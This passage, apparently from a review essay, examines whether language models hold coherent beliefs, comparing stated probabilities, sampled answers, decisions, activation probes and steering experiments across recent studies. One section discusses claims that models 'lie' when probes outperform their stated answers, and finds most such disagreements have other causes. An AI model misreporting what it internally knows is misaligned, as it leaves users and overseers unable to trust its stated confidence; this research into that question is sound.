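Suppose the correct probability is 0.4, a false alarm has a loss of 3 and a missed case has a loss of 7. Acting is the better choice when the probability is above 0.3, so not acting here adds 1 to the average loss. If the model states 0.2 and doesn't act, all of this extra loss comes from the stated probability. If it states 0.4 and doesn't act, all of it comes from not acting on that probability. If it states 0.2 but acts anyway, the extra loss is 0, because the stated probability contributes 1 and the decision to act against it contributes −1. A negative contribution from the decision suggests that the model used a better belief to decide than the one it reported.

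On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors of either kind. Without reasoning, it often failed to act on its stated probabilities. Sun and colleagues then put the probability in the prompt, so the model only had to apply the costs. It reliably chose the right action with reasoning, but did so only 87 to 90% of the time without it. Some of the mismatch therefore came from trouble applying the costs rather than from a second belief.

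*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning also brought actions closer to beliefs in a simple grid world. The researchers decoded the beliefs of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from its activations, then estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action according to those beliefs. The loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after reasoning. In three of the failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

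In small models, stated probabilities and decisions can improve separately. When Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for accurate probabilities, its decisions in separate conversations improved much less than its probabilities. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but barely changed the probabilities. If one belief determined both, improving that belief should have improved both. However, training might have changed only how the model reports the belief.

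Rewarding stated probabilities and decisions on separate examples improved both. A model trained this way could give matching answers because it had learned two separate, accurate routines, and the same could be true of the highly capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested. The model's mistakes would be more informative than its correct answers. Two separate routines would be unlikely to overestimate the same patients' risk, whereas a single mistaken belief would affect both the stated probability and the decision.

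## Can a model's internal activations show which readout is right?

Smolin and Wilder found that one number per case can predict both a model's stated probabilities and its decisions. Behaviour alone can't show whether the model computes such a number. With an open model, though, researchers can examine the computation. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, called *activations*. Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, has 2,048 activations per token in each layer.

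A *probe* is a small separate program that estimates something from these activations alone, without the prompt. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Researchers choose the weights using examples with known answers, then test the probe on new ones. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

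Suppose a model states a 0.67 probability of heads but answers "heads" in 82% of runs. A probe of its activations can't show on its own which number reflects the model's belief, because the probe gets its scale from its training examples. A probe trained on correct probabilities will tend to return 0.67, and one trained on the shares of sampled answers will tend to return 0.82. To learn which readout is right, researchers need tests that depend less on the choice of examples, such as measuring how the activations change when the model gets new evidence and what happens when they alter the activations.

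### Beliefs about a list of numbers

Llama 3.2 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities give a full distribution over the next number in a list. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the model random numbers from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. At first the model spread its probability evenly over the whole range. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely matched the true distribution. A histogram of 100 such numbers would look ragged, so the model seems to be fitting a bell curve.

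They then varied the mean from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation from 20 to 200, and recorded the activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. The activations formed smooth, curved surfaces, and their position on a surface depended on the mean and standard deviation. Activations in other Llama models and two other model families formed similar shapes.

Linear probes distinguished nine means with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last, compared with 0.11 for guessing. The probe weights for a mean of 350 lay roughly between those for 300 and 400. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs of higher means, because the direction that corresponds to a higher mean changes along the curve.

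In another test, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700. The mean of the model's predictions quickly moved to 700, but their spread jumped and took about 300 tokens to return to normal, as if the model had become uncertain about the kind of distribution behind the list. After 300 of the new numbers, an ideal observer who assumed a single fixed normal distribution would still predict a mean of only 392, with a standard deviation of 196.

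Llama could still have been Bayesian despite its faster response, because a Bayesian observer who thought the source might change would also give the old numbers less weight. When the researchers switched the source back and forth, the model adapted faster after later switches, as we'd expect if it was learning that switches happen.

Finally, they tried *steering*, or adding something to the activations to change the output. To move the predicted mean from 300 to 500, they added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The mean reached 500, but the standard deviation rose far above 100, because the activations lie on a curved surface and a straight line between two points leaves it. Moving the activations along the surface kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. Steering one belief can therefore accidentally change another.

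### Posterior or next prediction?

Sarfati and colleagues describe these surfaces as encoding a posterior over the mean and spread of the source, but the results would look the same if the activations encoded only the prediction for the next number. An ideal observer who knows the standard deviation is 100 is uncertain about the mean by about 10 after 100 numbers and by about 3 after 1,000. The standard deviation of the predicted next number barely changes, from 100.5 to 100.05. A probe for the predicted mean and spread can't distinguish these two posteriors, just as a prediction for one toss can't distinguish Beta(8,4) from Beta(2,1).

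A better test compares contexts of equal length that lead to the same next prediction but different later ones. Length matters because models also keep track of position, so a difference between short and long lists could simply reflect that. For example, a source might repeatedly produce two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. After the first bit of a group, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But the third will equal the second if the first was 0, and will be its opposite if the first was 1.

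In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, on this source. An observer working out where each group starts can be in 36 different belief states, each a set of probabilities for the source's hidden states. They used linear regression to find these probabilities in the network's activations. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the distances between the correct ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. So the network stored information that it would need only later, although it was trained only to predict the next bit.

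The researchers found the full pattern only when they combined all the layers. By the last layer, a network can discard information it doesn't need for the next prediction, so a probe there could miss part of a belief. In a second source, which had three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the regression recovered it. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the correct beliefs among the contexts, so it wasn't an artifact of the regression.

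*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) formally defines a *belief state* as a summary of the context that predicts the whole future as well as the full context does. A complete copy of the context would qualify, so keeping enough information to meet the definition is easy. The network also arranged the information in the same pattern as an ideal observer's probabilities, which is stronger evidence. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that networks with a quite different design also develop such patterns.

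In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues merged five hidden processes into a single stream of symbols. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained networks used about 10. When the processes were linked, the networks still represented them separately at first and only gradually added dimensions for the links. Until then, they lost information about how the processes varied together. Unlike in the source with the third bit, each belief here has its own next prediction, so the experiment can't show whether the network encodes beliefs or predictions.

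Such structures are harder to find in a model trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows what the correct beliefs are. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma 2 9B for groups of features that form triangles or similar shapes and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. In none of three randomly assembled groups did it do so. One of the five, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, also had the highest steering score, at 0.42, but a random group reached 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Since the main test uses next-token probabilities, it can't show that these groups encode more than the next prediction.

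### When a probe and an answer disagree

Probes are often more accurate than a model's answers, so some researchers have concluded that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined these disagreements in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On one set of true and false claims, GPT-J's option probabilities favoured the right answer 50% of the time, while a linear probe was right 71% of the time. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the figures were 62% and 63%.

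Disagreements in which the output was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were common only for the set of claims, where the probe also made many errors. Most disagreements had other causes. Sometimes the output was confident while the probe was unsure, and sometimes each did better on different questions. In four of six comparisons, the average of the two was more accurate than either alone.

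The probes also had an unfair advantage because they were trained on many correct answers and the models were not. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on the same kind of question, its answers beat the original model's probe by 7 and 4 percentage points on two of the three datasets. On the third, the probe was still 2 points ahead.

The same problem affects newer results. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events from news articles. The model wrote an answer and the probability that it was correct, and the researchers trained a probe to predict the answer's correctness. The stated probability and the probe separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, with an AUC of 0.76. But the stated probabilities were less well calibrated, with an average error of 0.093 compared with 0.044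 for the probe. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time.

This doesn't show that the model privately believed 0.70. Like Dixon's calibration formula, the probe could have corrected a sincere but overconfident belief of 0.93. For GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, the probe also ranked the answers better, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.69 for the stated probability. A change of scale wouldn't improve the ranking, so the activations must contain some information that isn't in the stated numbers.

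The researchers also removed one article from the prompt, or added a fake one, and measured how the forecast and the probe's output changed. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. These results are consistent with a single belief influencing both, but the article could also have influenced each separately.

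### Does the probe supply the belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside models because they consider the behavioural evidence inadequate. They argue that a model may have no preferences and that it affects the world almost entirely through text. Researchers can also inspect and edit every number in a model's computation, which they can't do with a human brain. The argument about limited behaviour has weakened since 2024, because models now carry out long tasks as agents, but researchers still have the advantage of full access.

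Yamin and colleagues object that many probes need correct labels, which bring in outside information and make it hard to interpret the results as the model's own beliefs. The coin shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's activations record only the number of heads in ten tosses. The correct probability of heads on the next toss is then

(number of heads + 1) / 12

A linear probe trained on correct probabilities would learn this formula and calculate 0.67 for 7 heads itself, even if the model never calculated a probability. Shuffling the labels wouldn't expose the problem, because the activations do contain the number of heads.

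Researchers could instead train the probe on the model's own stated probabilities and test whether the probe predicts the model's decisions in other prompts. This doesn't require correct labels, but the probe would reproduce any distortion in the stated probabilities.

Yamin and colleagues call the two approaches complementary and see their own tests as a way to apply one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, that the model must use the belief. A probe alone can't establish that the model uses a belief. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected that an earlier step in a calculation was corrupt, but the models didn't use this information when they stated their confidence, which mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

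### Where stated confidence comes from

To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked how confident it was. The activations at the line break just after the answer couldn't depend on this request, because the request came later. Steering those activations still raised or lowered the stated confidence, while steering the activations at the next token had no effect.

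They also replaced the activations at the line break with those from a different question. The stated confidence moved towards the model's confidence in its answer to that question, although the prompt still contained the original question and answer. When they stopped the model from attending to the question and answer as it gave its rating, the rating changed no more often than in a control test. With a short prompt, blocking attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. The model apparently evaluates its answer as soon as it has written it, then retrieves that evaluation when asked for a rating. So, at least when a model rates its own answers, the request doesn't create all of the confidence it states.

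The model's stated confidence reflects more than its token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the point where the model produces its answer didn't affect its stated confidence. Stated confidence and option probabilities may therefore come from partly different computations, in which case neither is simply a distorted version of the other.

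In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found one direction in Qwen2.5 7B's activations that tracks how often the model answers a question correctly and another that tracks its stated confidence. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. They conclude that models "know" when they are likely to be wrong but fail to express it.

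The angle is weak evidence for that conclusion. Two quantities can rise and fall together even if the model represents them along perpendicular directions, just as walking up a north-facing road on a hill can take you both north and up. The activations for the two directions also came from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a rating. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be about as close to perpendicular as these two.

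Adjusting a model's internal activations could also change its stated confidence. On mathematics questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence fell from 45% to 18% or rose to 86%, depending on the direction and strength of the adjustment. But the adjustment might change the model's report without changing its belief.

### One intervention, several readouts

A stronger test would be to change the activations once and measure several readouts. Suppose a model believes that a coin has a 0.60 chance of landing heads. The researcher puts a record of the coin's tosses at the start of the prompt, changes the activations there, and asks a different question in each of several copies of the conversation. The table shows the results to expect if the change raises the belief to 0.75, and if it affects only the number the model states.

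| Readout | Before | Belief rises to 0.75 | Only the stated number changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Share of "heads" in samples at T = 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Bet that risks 2 dollars to win 1 | refuse | accept | refuse |

All three readouts could move together even if the model had no shared belief. For example, a push that made the model represent 9 heads instead of 7 would raise every readout, even if the model calculated each one separately from the number of heads. The researcher should therefore also ask the model how many heads there were. If it still answers 7 while all its probabilities rise, the push probably changed something between the evidence and the answers. Pushes of the same size in random directions should have no such effect, and probabilities for unrelated events should stay the same. If the activations lie along a curve,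 the push should follow it, or it may change the model's certainty as well as its expectation.

The closest existing experiment is in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions by choosing from options 1 to 4, or chose option 5 to abstain. The researchers took the difference between the model's average activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations on 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from option 5 to the other options, and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence.

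The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that confidence drives decisions. The model always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 had the highest probability. The shift in probability and the decision to abstain are therefore almost the same measurement. The researchers also defined confidence as the gap between the best answer and option 5, so the push they applied to the activations might partly represent a tendency to choose option 5. Asking for a probability in one prompt and a bet in another would avoid both problems.

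Their results with separate prompts are more informative, though not causal. GPT-4o's option probabilities when it couldn't abstain predicted whether it would abstain when given that option. At a confidence of 77%, it abstained about half the time. Adding stated confidence improved the predictions in all four models they analysed. They take this, together with what they could decode from the activations, as evidence of an internal state richer than either measure. But the improved predictions alone don't show that such a state exists, because two noisy measurements of a single belief would also predict better together than separately.

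*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the internal representation of an answer the model hadn't chosen tended to move its final decision towards that answer. This is causal evidence linking an internal state to decisions, but a joint test would also have to show that the same change moves the model's stated probabilities.

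A successful joint test would show that the readouts depend on a common quantity, but not whether that quantity is 0.67 or 0.82, because a push on activations isn't measured in units of probability. Researchers could calibrate the readouts with evidence of known strength. Suppose the prompt adds a hint about the next toss that is twice as likely to appear if the coin will land heads. The hint should double the odds of heads, which would raise a belief of 0.67 to 0.80. If the stated probability rises to 0.80 while the share of sampled heads rises from 0.82 to 0.95, the stated odds have doubled but the sampled odds have roughly quadrupled, which suggests that the samples exaggerate the model's confidence. This assumes that the model updates correctly, so researchers would first have to find a task on which it does.
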